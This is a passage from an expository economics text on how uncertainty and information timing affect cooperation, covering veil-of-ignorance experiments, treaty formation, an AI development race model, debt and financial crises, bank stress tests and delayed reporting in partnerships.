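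Suppose three neighbours expect a series of proposals. Each proposal gives 3 to each of two neighbours and takes 4 from the third, who is chosen by chance. If proposals need unanimous consent, the loser blocks every one. If a majority is enough, they all pass, and each neighbour expects to gain (3 + 3 − 4)/3 = 0.67 per proposal. They all prefer majority rule as long as they don't know who will lose. Repetition also makes majority rule less risky, because a neighbour has a one-in-three chance of losing from a single proposal but only about a one-in-six chance of being worse off after thirty. If the loser lost 7 instead of 4, each neighbour would expect a loss, and they would all choose unanimity.

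In Buchanan and Tullock's general account, requiring more people to consent reduces the harm a voter expects from decisions made against their wishes, but makes decisions harder to reach. Each voter wants the rule that minimizes the sum of this expected harm and the effort of deciding. The argument is weaker when people can foresee their position. Someone in a permanent minority will insist on a veto, and rich voters may reasonably expect to stay rich.

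### Experiments behind the veil

People who only imagine a veil of ignorance still know their own position. The exercise can change their view of what is fair, but they keep any reason they had to refuse a deal that costs them money.

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, tested whether veil-of-ignorance reasoning changes moral judgments. One dilemma asks whether to push a person off a footbridge to stop a trolley that will otherwise kill five others. Some participants first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six people, which meant a five-in-six chance of surviving if the decision-maker pushed and one in six otherwise. They said what they would want for themselves, then judged the ordinary version of the dilemma. They were more likely to approve of pushing than participants who judged the ordinary version without this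 step.

The researchers found the same shift in dilemmas about medicine and self-driving cars, and in a real donation. *Want to be fair?* (Brancaccio and Shin, 2020) describes the donation as $200 that could cure two people of blindness in India or one in the United States. In another test, 735 participants judged whether a self-driving car should sacrifice its passenger to save nine pedestrians. Both groups first worked through probabilities, but one imagined a one-in-ten chance of being the passenger and the other a nine-in-ten chance. Only the one-in-ten version gives all ten people equal weight, and it led to more approval of saving the nine. This suggests that impartiality matters, and not just practice with probabilities or with other people's points of view.

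In a follow-up during the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans judged whether a doctor could give the last ventilator to a 25-year-old instead of a 65-year-old who had arrived moments earlier. Of the 1,256 people in the main analysis, 53% approved without the exercise and 61% after it. The increase was largest among those aged 60 or over, from 33% to 62%, although there were only 110 of them.

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies with 2,508 participants. People harvested trees for a bonus in groups of four, with an AI assistant, and some had much richer fields than others. Each participant chose whether the assistant would help the most disadvantaged or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with rich fields. Some really did not know which field they had when they chose, while others chose after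 finding out.

Choosing before learning their own position multiplied participants' odds of helping the worst-off by 9.3 in a small initial study, and by 2.6 and 2.2 in two studies with about 890 participants each. It also had an effect when participants knew that the other players were bots. It had no clear effect when the researchers replaced the descriptions of the two principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B", so the wording may explain part of the effect.

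After the harvest, the researchers gave people new positions and asked them to choose again. In the second study, among people who had chosen to help the worst-off but would now gain by switching, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had not. This is weaker evidence of lasting commitment than it seems, because the second choice was hypothetical and many in the comparison group had probably first picked the principle because they had a poor field.

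The two sets of experiments don't settle the dispute between Harsanyi and Rawls. In the footbridge case, somebody dies whatever the decision, so the options are equal under maximin, while saving five gives the higher average utility. The harvesting game does involve a trade-off between helping the worst-off and maximizing the total. The bonus was at most £1.50, and people who maximize expected utility should hardly mind risk at such stakes, so Harsanyi's theory would predict more support for the largest harvest. But Weidinger and colleagues found that mentions of fairness predicted choices behind the veil far better than attitudes to risk did, which also doesn't fit the idea that people choose maximin out of caution.

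Paulo and Pölzler (2020) argue in *X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments* that such results can bear on ethics, because a judgment that most people favour behind the veil of ignorance gains some support if the veil is effective and robust.

### Treaties signed before countries know what they will gain

Governments' actual uncertainty about how they will be affected can change which agreements they sign, even if nobody's sense of fairness changes. In *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, Na and Shin (1998) argue that similar countries cooperate more easily, and that countries are more similar before they learn how pollution will affect each of them. Better science may therefore do harm by making cooperation more difficult if it arrives before the negotiations.

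In their model, three countries decide whether to join a treaty and then how much pollution to cut. Country i's payoff is

θᵢ × (total cuts by all countries) − ½ × (its own cuts)²

where θᵢ is its benefit from each unit cut anywhere. Members choose the cuts that maximize their combined payoff, so each cuts by the sum of the members' θ. An outsider cuts only by its own θ and benefits from everyone else's effort. No country can pay another.

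Suppose the benefits are 1, 2 and 3, but nobody knows which country has which. Each country then expects a benefit of 2. If all three join, each cuts 6 and expects a payoff of 2 × 18 − 18 = 18. A country that stays out cuts 2 while the others cut 4 each, and its expected payoff is 2 × 10 − 2 = 18. In the model, countries join when they are indifferent, so all three sign.

Once they know their benefits, their payoffs are:

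| | Country with θ = 1 | Country with θ = 2 | Country with θ = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three join | 0 | 18 | 36 | 54 |
| It alone stays out | 10.5 | 18 | 22.5 | |
| No treaty | 5.5 | 10 | 13.5 | 29 |

The country with the smallest benefit won't join. The other two could form their own treaty, but the country with θ = 2 would get 9.5 from it, less than the 10 it gets with no treaty. So no treaty forms, and the total falls from 54 to 29. The governments in this model are risk-neutral, so unlike in the Hirshleifer effect, none of the loss comes from losing insurance. Almost all of it comes from losing the treaty, since uninformed countries without a treaty would have got a total of 30. That is 1 more than informed countries get, because uninformed countries would have spread the same cuts more evenly.

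*International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, a later paper by Finus and Pintassilgo with the same main title, extends the model to any number of countries. If countries do not know their benefits when they decide whether to join a treaty, three of them join. If they learn their benefits first and there are at least four countries, only the two with the most to gain join. Ignorance thus makes cooperation somewhat easier in larger groups, but cooperation remains far from complete.

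The harm also depends on what countries learn. Suppose the three countries share one benefit parameter θ, equally likely to be 1 or 3. Without the news, each cuts 6 and expects a payoff of 18. With the news, each cuts 3 if θ is 1 and 9 if θ is 3, and the expected payoff rises to 22.5. The news doesn't divide the countries, because it is the same for all of them, and it lets them match their cuts to the benefit.

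Payments between countries can also reverse the result. In the table, the payoffs each country would get by being the only one to stay out add up to 10.5 + 18 + 22.5 = 51, which is less than the treaty's total of 54. The country with the largest benefit can pay the others enough to join, so that each ends up 1 better off than by staying out. With payments and ten or more countries, Finus and Pintassilgo find that total payoffs are highest when countries learn before they negotiate. Countries that differ more gain more from sharing the work efficiently, and only treaty members get that gain.

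Fujita (2005), in *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, concludes that when countries can pay each other, the timing of the news matters less than how the others respond if one country leaves. If they all go back to acting alone, a treaty that includes every country is stable, however many there are, before or after learning. In the example above, this threat lowers the three countries' outside options from 51 to 29, which leaves far more room for a deal. But the threat is hard to believe, because if the country with θ = 1 left, the other two would get 30 between them by continuing to cooperate and only 23.5 by acting alone.

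Uncertainty may also help in a different way when countries can influence the risk. Nkuiya, Marrouch and Bahel (2014), in *International environmental agreements under endogenous uncertainty*, find that full cooperation is possible in their model only if the uncertainty depends on what the countries do.

### What rivals know in a technology race

Information about positions can also matter when there is no agreement to sign. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, set by chance, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if a rival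 does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e measures enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

For two teams, these assumptions lead to the following choices, with s never above 1:

- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose s = μ/(2e).
- If each team knows only its own capability c, it chooses s = c/(1 + e).
- If both capabilities are public, a team that leads by Δ chooses s = Δ/e and wins.

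The last formula follows from the weaker team's option to overtake the leader by setting its own safety just below s − Δ. Overtaking benefits the weaker team if s − Δ is more than (1 − e)s, which is what it gets by losing. The leader therefore keeps s at or below Δ/e.

Averaging over all possible capabilities gives these chances of disaster:

| | Neither knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
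|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = ½, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows nothing about the gap has little reason to cut its precautions, since a small cut probably won't change who wins. If both teams know that they are almost level, a small cut decides the race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. The first row fits this conclusion, but in the last row the race is safer when capabilities are published than when each team knows only its own, because a team with a clear lead learns that it can be careful without losing its lead.

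Teams usually know something about their own work, so the realistic policy choice is often between private and public information. The model provides no general case for secrecy in that choice. It also treats capabilities as fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that a team will invest more or give up when it learns it is behind.

### When the parties can reopen the agreement

Once people know their position, some will want to change the agreement. A binding contract protects Clara and Dan because the lucky farmer can't change it without the other's consent. Neighbours can also make their voting rule hard to amend.

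Countries can often withdraw from a treaty. Suppose the three countries sign before learning their benefits, and the country with θ = 1 then learns it will get 0 inside the treaty and 10.5 outside. If it can withdraw and the others can't pay it to stay, the treaty collapses, as it would have if they had learned their benefits before signing. If the others can pay it, they can renegotiate and keep the total of 54, so each country still expects 18 when it signs. But in that case they could also have reached a deal after learning their benefits. Signing early therefore makes a difference only when something prevents the country with θ = 1 from withdrawing.

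A safety pledge between rival AI teams has the same weakness. If both promise full safety before they know their capabilities, a team that later finds itself slightly behind can win by secretly cutting its precautions.

Leaving an agreement is less tempting if the next round of talks might fail. Karp and Sakamoto (2018), in *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, model countries that can't make long-term commitments, punish each other or offer rewards, and that are unsure what will happen if they reopen negotiations. Patient countries can reach an effective agreement after a series of short-lived, ineffective ones. They must also believe that cooperation is possible but hard to achieve, because they would have less to lose by abandoning a treaty if they thought a good replacement would be easy to negotiate.

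## Debt that trades because nobody examines it

Someone buying a financial security can usually choose whether to investigate it first, whereas people in the arrangements described so far received news about a harvest or a treaty's benefits whether or not they wanted it. If investigating costs everyone more than it could save them, buyers and sellers remain equally ignorant, and neither has to worry that the other knows more. Several economists argue that this is why people accept bank deposits and other short-term debt as money, and that financial crises begin when investigating becomes worthwhile.

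### Why debt is seldom worth examining

Erin owns a bundle of mortgages. It has a 98% chance of paying 120 and a 2% chance of paying only 50 because many homeowners default. She wants to raise cash from Farid, who knows little about mortgages. If Farid bought the whole bundle, he would be at a disadvantage when trading with experts, who would sell him bundles they knew would pay 50 and buy the ones they knew would pay 120.

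*Financial Intermediaries and Liquidity Creation* (Gorton and Pennacchi, 1990) proposes dividing such assets into parts. Erin could sell Farid a claim to the first 50 that the mortgages pay, and sell the rest to experts. Farid's claim pays 50 in either case, so an expert can't profit at his expense by knowing more. Gorton and Pennacchi see bank deposits as claims of this kind, and use the same reasoning to justify deposit insurance.

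A riskless claim raises only 50 from Farid, although the bundle is worth 118.6 on average. Dang, Gorton and Holmström (2020), in *Ignorance, Debt and Financial Crises*, allow the claim to carry some risk as long as it is information-insensitive, meaning that its value varies too little to justify the cost of examining it.

If Erin promises to pay 100 out of the mortgages and hands over whatever they pay if that is less, her debt is worth

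0.98 × 100 + 0.02 × 50 = 99

If Farid pays 99 without looking, he loses 49 in the bad outcome. Examining the mortgages first would let him avoid that loss, saving him 0.02 × 49 = 0.98 on average. If an examination costs 1.5, he is better off buying without one. As long as Erin knows no more than he does, he has no reason to fear that she is selling him a bad bundle. Gita, who may later take the debt from Farid as payment, can reason the same way about him.

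For any security with payoff s and price p, the value of examining it is the smaller of two averages:

min( E[max(p − s, 0)], E[max(s − p, 0)] )

When the price is fair, the expected loss that a buyer avoids by turning down a bad security equals the expected profit from finding a good one. Here, the avoided loss is 0.02 × 49 and the profit is 0.98 × 1, and both come to 0.98.

Dang, Gorton and Holmström show that debt gives people less reason to investigate than any other security of equal value based on the same asset. Farid could instead pay 99 for an 83.5% share of the mortgages. In the bad outcome his share would pay 41.7, compared with 50 for the debt, so examining the mortgages would save him about 1.15 instead of 0.98. Debt gives him less reason to examine them because its holder receives everything left in the bad outcome. For the same reason, debt makes good collateral for other debt.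 For example, bank loans back deposits, and bonds back many overnight loans.

In Robert Townsend's older theory of debt, lenders examine a borrower only after a missed payment, so the cheaper the examination, the better. By contrast, Dang, Gorton and Holmstrom (2019) argue in *The Information View of Financial Crises* that for debt people use as money, an infinite examination cost would be ideal.

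Their survey describes the money Americans used before 1863, which they did have to examine. Hundreds of banks issued their own notes, which traded at varying discounts away from the issuing bank. Merchants looked up each note in a printed guide and held it to the light to check for pinholes. Banks stored notes on pins, so a note with many holes had often been in a bank and was probably genuine. The discounts reflected the risks of different banks quite well. Even so, trade was slow and led to disputes, and people who couldn't judge the notes lost money to brokers who could.

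### When the odds worsen

Now suppose house prices fall and the chance of the bad outcome rises from 2% to 10%. Erin's promise of 100 is now worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 95. If Farid pays 95 without looking, he loses 45 in the bad outcome, so examining the mortgages saves him 0.1 × 45 = 4.5 on average, three times what the examination costs.

To stop him from examining them, Erin has to put less of his money at risk. With a chance q of the bad outcome and a price p, he doesn't examine them if

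q × (p − 50) ≤ 1.5, or p ≤ 50 + 1.5/q

At 10%, the highest price is 50 + 15 = 65. For a promise of D to be worth 65, 0.9D + 0.1 × 50 must equal 65, so D is about 67.

| Chance of the bad outcome | Value of a promise of 100 | Average saving from examining it | Largest promise, up to 100, that avoids examination | Cash it raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99 | 0.98 | 100 | 99 |
| 3% | 98.5 | 1.46 | 100 | 98.5 |
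| 5% | 97.5 | 2.38 | 81.6 | 80 |
| 10% | 95 | 4.5 | 66.7 | 65 |
| 20% | 90 | 8 | 59.4 | 57.5 |

When the chance of the bad outcome rises from 2% to 10%, the original promise loses 4% of its value, but the cash Erin can raise without an examination falls by 34%. The first 50 of the price is safe either way, so only the rest gives Farid a reason to investigate. Because the bad outcome is five times as likely, he will risk only a fifth as much without looking, 15 instead of 75. Erin was using 49 of that 75, so her funding barely changes until the chance reaches about 3.1%, and then it falls quickly.

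She could compensate Farid with a higher interest rate by keeping the promise at 100 and lowering the price, but he would still want to examine the mortgages until the price fell to 65. She would then raise the same 65 as before but owe 100 instead of 67. This is why Dang and colleagues expect lenders in these markets to react to bad news mainly by lending less or asking for more collateral, rather than by charging more.

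Erin could also let Farid investigate. He would then pay up to 98.3 for a promise of 100 that passed and 50 for one that failed, which would just cover his costs on average. Erin would raise 93.5 on average, far more than 65, so she might well prefer this if she could cope with a one-in-ten chance of getting only 50. This works less well for a bank that must be able to repay its depositors every day. Investigating also gives Farid information that Gita lacks. If she thinks he would keep good debt and sell bad debt, she will offer little more than 50, and she may think so even if he has never investigated.

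### Runs without large losses

Banks and securities dealers face Erin's problem in the market for repurchase agreements, or repos. The borrower hands over a bond for cash and agrees to buy it back, usually the next day. If the lender gives $90 for a $100 bond, the 10% difference is called a haircut. A bank that borrowed the full $100 against the same bond yesterday must find the other $10 elsewhere today, just as if a depositor had withdrawn it.

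Gorton and Ordoñez (2012), in *Collateral Crises*, describe the financial crisis of 2007–2008 as a run of this kind. Haircuts on some types of collateral rose to 100%, which meant nobody would lend against them. But Gorton and Ordoñez cite an estimate that investors who held $1.9 trillion of top-rated subprime mortgage bonds, issued between 2004 and 2007, had lost only 0.17% of their principal by February 2011. Lenders in 2008 couldn't know this, and some may have stopped lending simply because they expected much larger losses.

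A fall in lending therefore doesn't show by itself whether information was the problem. In a study that Dang and colleagues review, Gallagher, Schmidt, Timmermann and Wermers tracked when people started to investigate by counting visits to the official filings of US money market funds, which invest in short-term debt and let investors withdraw at a fixed price per share. Few people looked at the filings before June 2011. When bad news came out about European banks, visits rose sharply, almost entirely for funds whose investors were mostly institutions. These funds also had the largest withdrawals, while less sophisticated investors in other funds tended to stay. Fund managers responded by selling debt from French and Belgian banks and by lending for shorter periods, which gave investors less reason to investigate.

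Pérignon, Thesmar and Vuillemey found a milder pattern in the European market for large certificates of deposit between 2008 and 2014. As the theory predicts, interest rates differed little across banks, and lenders adjusted how much they lent. The market as a whole never froze, but lenders cut off particular banks, and those banks tended to perform worse afterwards. By investigating, lenders directed money away from weak borrowers, a benefit missing from Erin and Farid's example.

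Gorton also studied US banking panics between 1863 and 1914. A panic occurred whenever unexpected news of a coming recession was bad enough to cross a threshold, and never otherwise. This resembles the sudden change in Erin's funding at 3.1%, although there were only five major panics.

A 2014 change in US rules required money market funds for institutions to regularly reveal the value of their assets, unless they held mainly government debt. Investors withdrew more than $1 trillion from the affected funds, and the share of government funds in the industry rose from 33% to 76%. Managers who stayed in business took more risk to offer higher returns. However, the rules also ended the fixed share price at the affected funds, and investors may have minded that more than the disclosure.

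### What New York hid in 1933

Banks are often secretive about their loans. Dang, Gorton, Holmström and Ordoñez argue that this secrecy helps banks issue deposits that nobody needs to examine. Regulators and bankers' associations have also concealed information to stop runs. In nineteenth-century panics, the New York clearinghouse, an association of banks, published a single combined balance sheet instead of its members' individual ones.

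Anderson and Copeland (2020), in *Information Management in Times of Crisis*, measured the effect of one such policy. After a wave of bank runs, the US government closed every bank from 6 to 9 March 1933. Before then, banks had to publish their balance sheets in local newspapers. New York's regulator suspended this requirement for state-chartered banks until 1935. The federal regulator soon reinstated it for nationally chartered banks, which often operated in the same areas.

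Anderson and Copeland compared deposits at the two types of bank between 1931 and 1934. Their sample, which had 661 banks in June 1933, excluded New York City, Albany and Buffalo, where banks were larger and had different customers. Their figures came from a subscription directory that bankers used to check on each other, so the data included balance sheets that ordinary depositors could not see.

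Before 1933, deposits at the state and national banks had fallen at a similar rate. They continued to fall afterwards, but more slowly at the state banks, whose deposits in 1933 were 3.4–4.4% higher than if they had fallen as fast as the national banks'. In 1934, there was no significant difference, even though the state banks' balance sheets were still secret. Federal deposit insurance had begun at the start of that year, and people with insured deposits had little reason to care what their bank owned.

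National banks could borrow from the Federal Reserve, while state banks could do so only if they were members. This difference in access doesn't seem to explain the result, because secrecy had a similar effect on member and non-member state banks. Anderson and Copeland also found no difference between state and national banks in neighbouring New Jersey, which hadn't suspended publication.

The study measures the gap in deposits between two groups of banks. A depositor who moved $100 from a national bank to a state bank would have widened that gap by $200 without changing total deposits, so we can't tell how much money stayed in the banking system because of secrecy. Depositors also had some reason to trust the average bank, because the government had just announced that only sound banks could reopen.

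The result also fits a theory that doesn't involve inspection costs. Bad news about a sound bank can start a run because depositors expect others to withdraw. Anderson and Copeland prefer this explanation, which is hard to separate from Erin and Farid's problem here because suspending publication both removed news that could start a run and made it more expensive to investigate a bank.

### How bad collateral builds up

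Ignorance can also make the next crisis worse. In Gorton and Ordoñez's model, firms borrow against land that may be valuable or worthless, and lenders can pay to find out which. Each plot's quality can change over time, so old examinations gradually become useless.

Suppose there are 100 firms, each with one plot of land. Lenders initially know which 80 plots are good and which 20 are worthless, so only 80 firms can borrow. Over the years, some good plots become worthless and some worthless plots become good, but the total number of good plots stays at 80. If nobody checks, lenders eventually think that every plot has an 80% chance of being good. If that is enough for them to lend without checking, all 100 firms can borrow.

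Bad news then reduces the number of good plots to 75. If lenders respond by checking every plot, 25 firms lose their loans, whereas only 5 would have lost them if lenders had known all along which plots were good. The damage depends on how long lenders have gone without checking, because that determines how many firms are borrowing against unexamined land. Firms may also borrow less to avoid an examination, as Erin did, and output falls then too.

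Gorton and Ordoñez nevertheless don't consider the boom a mistake. In their model, a firm with worthless land is just as productive as one with good land, so lending to it increases output. Their conclusion depends heavily on this assumption, because if firms with bad collateral also tended to have bad projects, lenders who didn't check would waste money during the boom as well as after it.

Even in their model, lenders check too little, because a person who lends for a short time gains nothing from making future lenders better informed. A planner who took the benefit to future lenders into account would have lenders check more often, but would not always remove the risk of a crisis, since the boom is valuable too.

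### The stress tests of 2009

In early 2009, investors were unsure what mortgage-related assets were worth and how much each large US bank had lost on them. The government ran stress tests to estimate how the 19 largest banks would fare in a severe recession, and published the results on 7 May. Ten of the banks needed more capital. In a later speech, the Federal Reserve's chairman, Ben Bernanke, called the tests one of the crisis's critical turning points because they gave investors "credible information about prospective losses at banks" (Federal Reserve, 2013).

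Morgan (2011), in *Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity*, reports that shares in the ten banks that needed capital had already fallen behind the others before the government announced the tests. Investors therefore seem to have worked out for themselves which banks were weak. These shares rose relative to the others in late February, when the government explained how banks could get capital and said it wouldn't use the results to nationalize them, and again when it published the results. The new information in the results was the size of each shortfall. After allowing for what investors had expected, Morgan found that banks with larger shortfalls had lower returns.

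Morgan concludes that the tests helped to end the panic, but only if we accept that a lack of information caused it. Share prices are also an indirect measure of whether lenders had become calmer, because short-term lending depends on people not needing to examine anything, and investors examine shares all the time.

The government also guaranteed, as part of the tests, to provide capital to any bank that couldn't raise it privately. Publishing a shortfall is much less dangerous if everyone knows the government will cover it. During the same crisis, the Federal Reserve didn't disclose which banks used its emergency loans, because it feared people would see borrowing as a sign of weakness.

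### When a regulator should publish

*Stress tests and information disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018) explains how either secrecy or disclosure can be the right policy. In its model, a bank needs a minimum amount of cash to avoid a run or to make a valuable investment. The bank's assets have an uncertain payoff, but it can remove the risk by selling them to investors for their average value, given what the investors know. A regulator has examined the bank and decides how much to reveal. Revealing that the bank is weak causes the Hirshleifer effect, because the information comes out before the bank has insured itself by selling its assets.

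In this example, 100 banks each need 100 in cash. A strong bank's assets are worth 110 on average and a weak bank's are worth 80, but no bank knows whether it is strong or weak. The table shows how many banks can sell their assets for at least 100.

| | Normal times: 70 strong, 30 weak | Bad times: 40 strong, 60 weak |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of a bank's assets | 101 | 92 |
| Regulator reveals nothing | 100 banks | 0 banks |
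| Regulator reveals everything | 70 banks | 40 banks |
| Regulator gives the best possible grades | 100 banks | 60 banks |

In normal times, investors who know nothing about a particular bank will pay 101 for its assets, so secrecy protects every bank. In bad times, they will pay only 92, which is too little to protect any of them. The regulator can then do better than secrecy by giving a high grade to all 40 strong banks and 20 of the weak ones. The average value in this group is (40 × 110 + 20 × 80)/60 = 100, so all 60 can get the cash they need. The other 40 weak banks receive a low grade and must hope that their assets turn out well.

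This may help explain why secrecy seemed to work in 1933 and disclosure in 2009. New York hid the differences between its state banks after the government had vouched for every bank that reopened. In 2009, investors seriously doubted large banks in general, so saying nothing would not have reassured them. The 2009 tests revealed more than the grades in this example would, since they gave each bank's shortfall. But the weak banks could get capital from the government, so they no longer depended on investors mistaking them for strong ones.

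Secrecy is harder to maintain if banks know their own condition. Suppose falling short of 100 costs a bank 40, and a strong bank has a 20% chance of falling short if it keeps its assets. Selling them avoids an expected loss of 8, so the bank won't accept less than 110 − 8 = 102. Even in normal times, it will refuse the 101 that investors offer when they know nothing. To raise the price to 102, the regulator must give 5 of the 30 weak banks a low grade. In bad times, only 14 weak banks can share the high grade, instead of 20. As with Ada and Ben, people or banks that know more about their own position are harder to keep in a shared arrangement.

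Sometimes it is better to give the high grade to a weaker bank than to one closer to 100. Including a bank worth 95 uses up 5 of the strong banks' surplus, while including one worth 80 uses up 20, but the first bank may have a good chance of reaching 100 without help. Goldstein and Leitner divide each bank's chance of falling short by the surplus it would use up, and choose the banks with the highest ratios. If the chances are 40% and 90%, the ratios are 8% and 4.5%, and the bank worth 95 comes first. If that bank's chance of falling short is only 10%, its ratio drops to 2%, and the bank worth 80 comes first.

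Investors in this model can't investigate banks themselves, whereas in 2011 investors did read the money market funds' filings. They must also trust the regulator to follow a grading rule that it chose before examining any banks. A regulator that could change the rule afterwards would be tempted to give a few more weak banks the high grade. Investors who expected this would pay less than 100 for the whole high-grade group, so the grade would protect nobody.

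## Why late or infrequent reports can support cooperation

New York's regulator withheld reports about assets that banks already held. Reports about people's conduct, by contrast, influence that conduct. Prompt reports let partners punish cheating quickly. But if the reports are unreliable, partners who react to each one will often punish honest conduct. In theory, they can do better by receiving the same reports later, several at a time, although laboratory experiments have given this idea little support.

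### Why honest partners must sometimes punish each other

Suppose Ada and Ben run a business together, and each secretly decides every month whether to do their share of the work or to cheat. Evdokimov and Rahman (2014), in *Cooperative Institutions*, used the following payoffs in an experiment:

| | Ben cooperates | Ben cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Ada cooperates | 15 each | Ada 0, Ben 20 |
| Ada cheats | Ada 20, Ben 0 | 2 each |

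Each person earns more that month by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both prefer the 15 each they get if both cooperate to the 2 each they get if both cheat. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the same two people play it repeatedly, each may cooperate now so that the other will cooperate later.

Ada and Ben can't see each other's work, and they learn their earnings only when the partnership ends. Until then, their only information is a monthly report that both see. The report is bad 25% of the time if both cooperate and 50% of the time if at least one cheats.

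If both always cooperate, every bad report is bad luck. They have to respond to it anyway, because a partner who expected forgiveness would cheat. Suppose a bad report costs each of them F in future earnings, for example because they then stop cooperating with some probability. Cheating gains Ben 5 this month and raises the chance of a bad report by 25 percentage points, so his incentive constraint is

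(0.5 − 0.25) × F ≥ 5

F must therefore be at least 20. Honest partners each lose this amount in one month out of four, or 5 a month on average, which leaves each with 15 − 5 = 10.

More generally, let π be the payoff from cooperation, g the gain from cheating, and q the chance of a bad signal when both are honest. If cheating makes a bad signal ℓ times as likely, the smallest sufficient punishment satisfies (ℓq − q)F = g. Its average cost is qF = g/(ℓ − 1), so the best payoff that each partner can get is

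v = π − g/(ℓ − 1)

Patience matters only because it makes the loss of future earnings a large enough penalty. If d is again the weight the partners put on the next period's payoff, ending cooperation for good costs each of them (10 − 2) × d/(1 − d), which is at least 20 if d is at least 0.714. More patient partners can end cooperation less often after a bad report, but the average cost stays at 5.

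Ada and Ben would avoid this loss if whoever cheated compensated the other. But the report doesn't show who cheated, and if Ada had to compensate Ben after every bad report, Ben would have a reason to cause one. Evdokimov and Rahman prove that the partners together can't average more than 20 in any equilibrium in which they respond only to the reports, even if they treat each other unequally.

### Two reports at a time

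Now suppose an accountant holds back the reports and releases them in pairs. Ada and Ben punish each other only if both reports are bad, which happens to honest partners with probability 1/16. If Ben cheats in one of the two months, the probability rises to 1/8. Deterring him takes a punishment of 80, because cheating raises the probability of punishment by 1/16 and 80 × 1/16 = 5. Honest partners lose an average of 5 every two months rather than every month, so each earns 12.5 a month instead of 10.

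Ben would gain 10 by cheating in both months, but his chance of punishment would rise from 1/16 to 1/4, an expected loss of 15. So a punishment that deters him from cheating in one month also deters him from cheating in both.

Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce developed this scheme in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (1991). With blocks of T reports, partners punish only if all of them are bad. The chance of this is qᵀ if both are honest and ℓqᵀ if one of them cheats once. The expected loss is still g/(ℓ − 1), but it now covers T months. If the partners care about each month in the block almost equally,

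v ≈ π − g/(T(ℓ − 1))

The scheme works only if Ada and Ben don't see the reports early. If they learned in January that the first report was good, they could no longer have two bad ones, and both could safely cheat in February. If the first report was bad, cheating in February would raise the chance of losing 80 from 25% to 50%, an expected loss of 20. A partner who hasn't seen January's report expects to lose the average of the two, ¾ × 0 + ¼ × 20 = 5, by cheating in February, which is just enough to cancel the gain. Early news splits one incentive constraint into two, one of which fails, much as it did with the coin toss.

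### What limits the length of a block

The punishment has to grow much faster than the block, because it happens more rarely:

| Reports per block | Chance that all are bad if both are honest | Punishment needed | Payoff for each partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 16 | 80 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 1 in 64 | 320 | 13.3 |
| 5 | 1 in 1,024 | 5,120 | 14 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 5.2 million | 14.5 |

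Partners can't lose more than their future cooperation is worth. In Evdokimov and Rahman's experiment, a match lasted 700 rounds on average, and each round of cooperation was worth at most 13 more than a round of mutual cheating. The largest possible punishment was therefore about 9,100, which was enough for blocks of five but not six. At 0.15 seconds per round, blocks of 20 would have required matches lasting more than 1,000 years on average.

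Longer blocks need a less forgiving rule, such as punishing when the number of bad reports reaches a cutoff. Honest partners can expect about 25 bad reports in a block of 100. Under the experiment's odds, they could deter cheating by ending cooperation with 72% probability whenever a block had 37 or more. Honest partners would reach that cutoff only about 0.5% of the time, and each would earn about 14.7 a round.

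### Patience, reaction times and reporting lags

Abreu and colleagues compared three changes: a lower interest rate, which makes future payoffs matter more; more frequent decisions; and faster reporting. The three are equivalent if partners can see each other's actions perfectly. If monitoring is noisy, a lower interest rate always makes more cooperation possible. But when the interest rate is already low, more frequent decisions and faster reporting always make less cooperation possible.

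To see why slower decisions help, suppose Ada and Ben must stick to each choice for two months before reviewing both reports. Cheating gains 10 over the two months but raises the chance of two bad reports from 1/16 to 1/4, so a punishment of 53.3 after two bad reports is enough to deter it. The punishment reduces each honest partner's payoff by an average of 3.3 every two months, leaving each with 13.3 a month. They do better than with paired reports alone because neither can cheat for just one month.

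The effect of very frequent decisions also depends on whether the news is good or bad. Suppose the business has a 1% chance of a breakdown each day, or 2% if someone cheats. A breakdown is twice as likely after cheating, so ℓ is 2 and the loss from false alarms equals the gain from cheating. Now suppose the only news is the arrival of a new customer, which has a 2% chance each day if both partners are honest and 1% if one cheats. The bad signal is then a day without a new customer, which has a 98% chance if both are honest and 99% if one cheats, so ℓ is only about 1.01. The loss from false alarms would be 98 times the gain from cheating, and cooperation would collapse. This matches Abreu and colleagues' finding that when decisions are very frequent, some cooperation can survive if the signals are bad news, but not if they are good news.

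Sannikov and Skrzypacz reach a stronger conclusion in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*. They study two firms that sell identical goods and try to keep the price high by limiting output. Each firm sees the market price but not the other's output. The firms can't collude at all if they can react very quickly to noisy information that arrives continuously, without sudden events, and depends only on their total output.

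Infrequent reports can support cooperation because random noise averages out over time. Suppose that cheating for a month would lower the month's average price by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies. Cheating for a day would then lower that day's price by only 0.18 of the daily standard deviation. If the firms start a price war whenever the price is in the lowest 5% of what they would expect without cheating, cheating raises the chance of a war from 5% to 26% in a monthly review, but only to 7% in a daily one. By the formula above, false alarms cost 0.24 times the gain from cheating with monthly reports and 2.3 times with daily ones. A stricter cutoff would make false alarms rarer but would require harsher punishments, which are also limited here.

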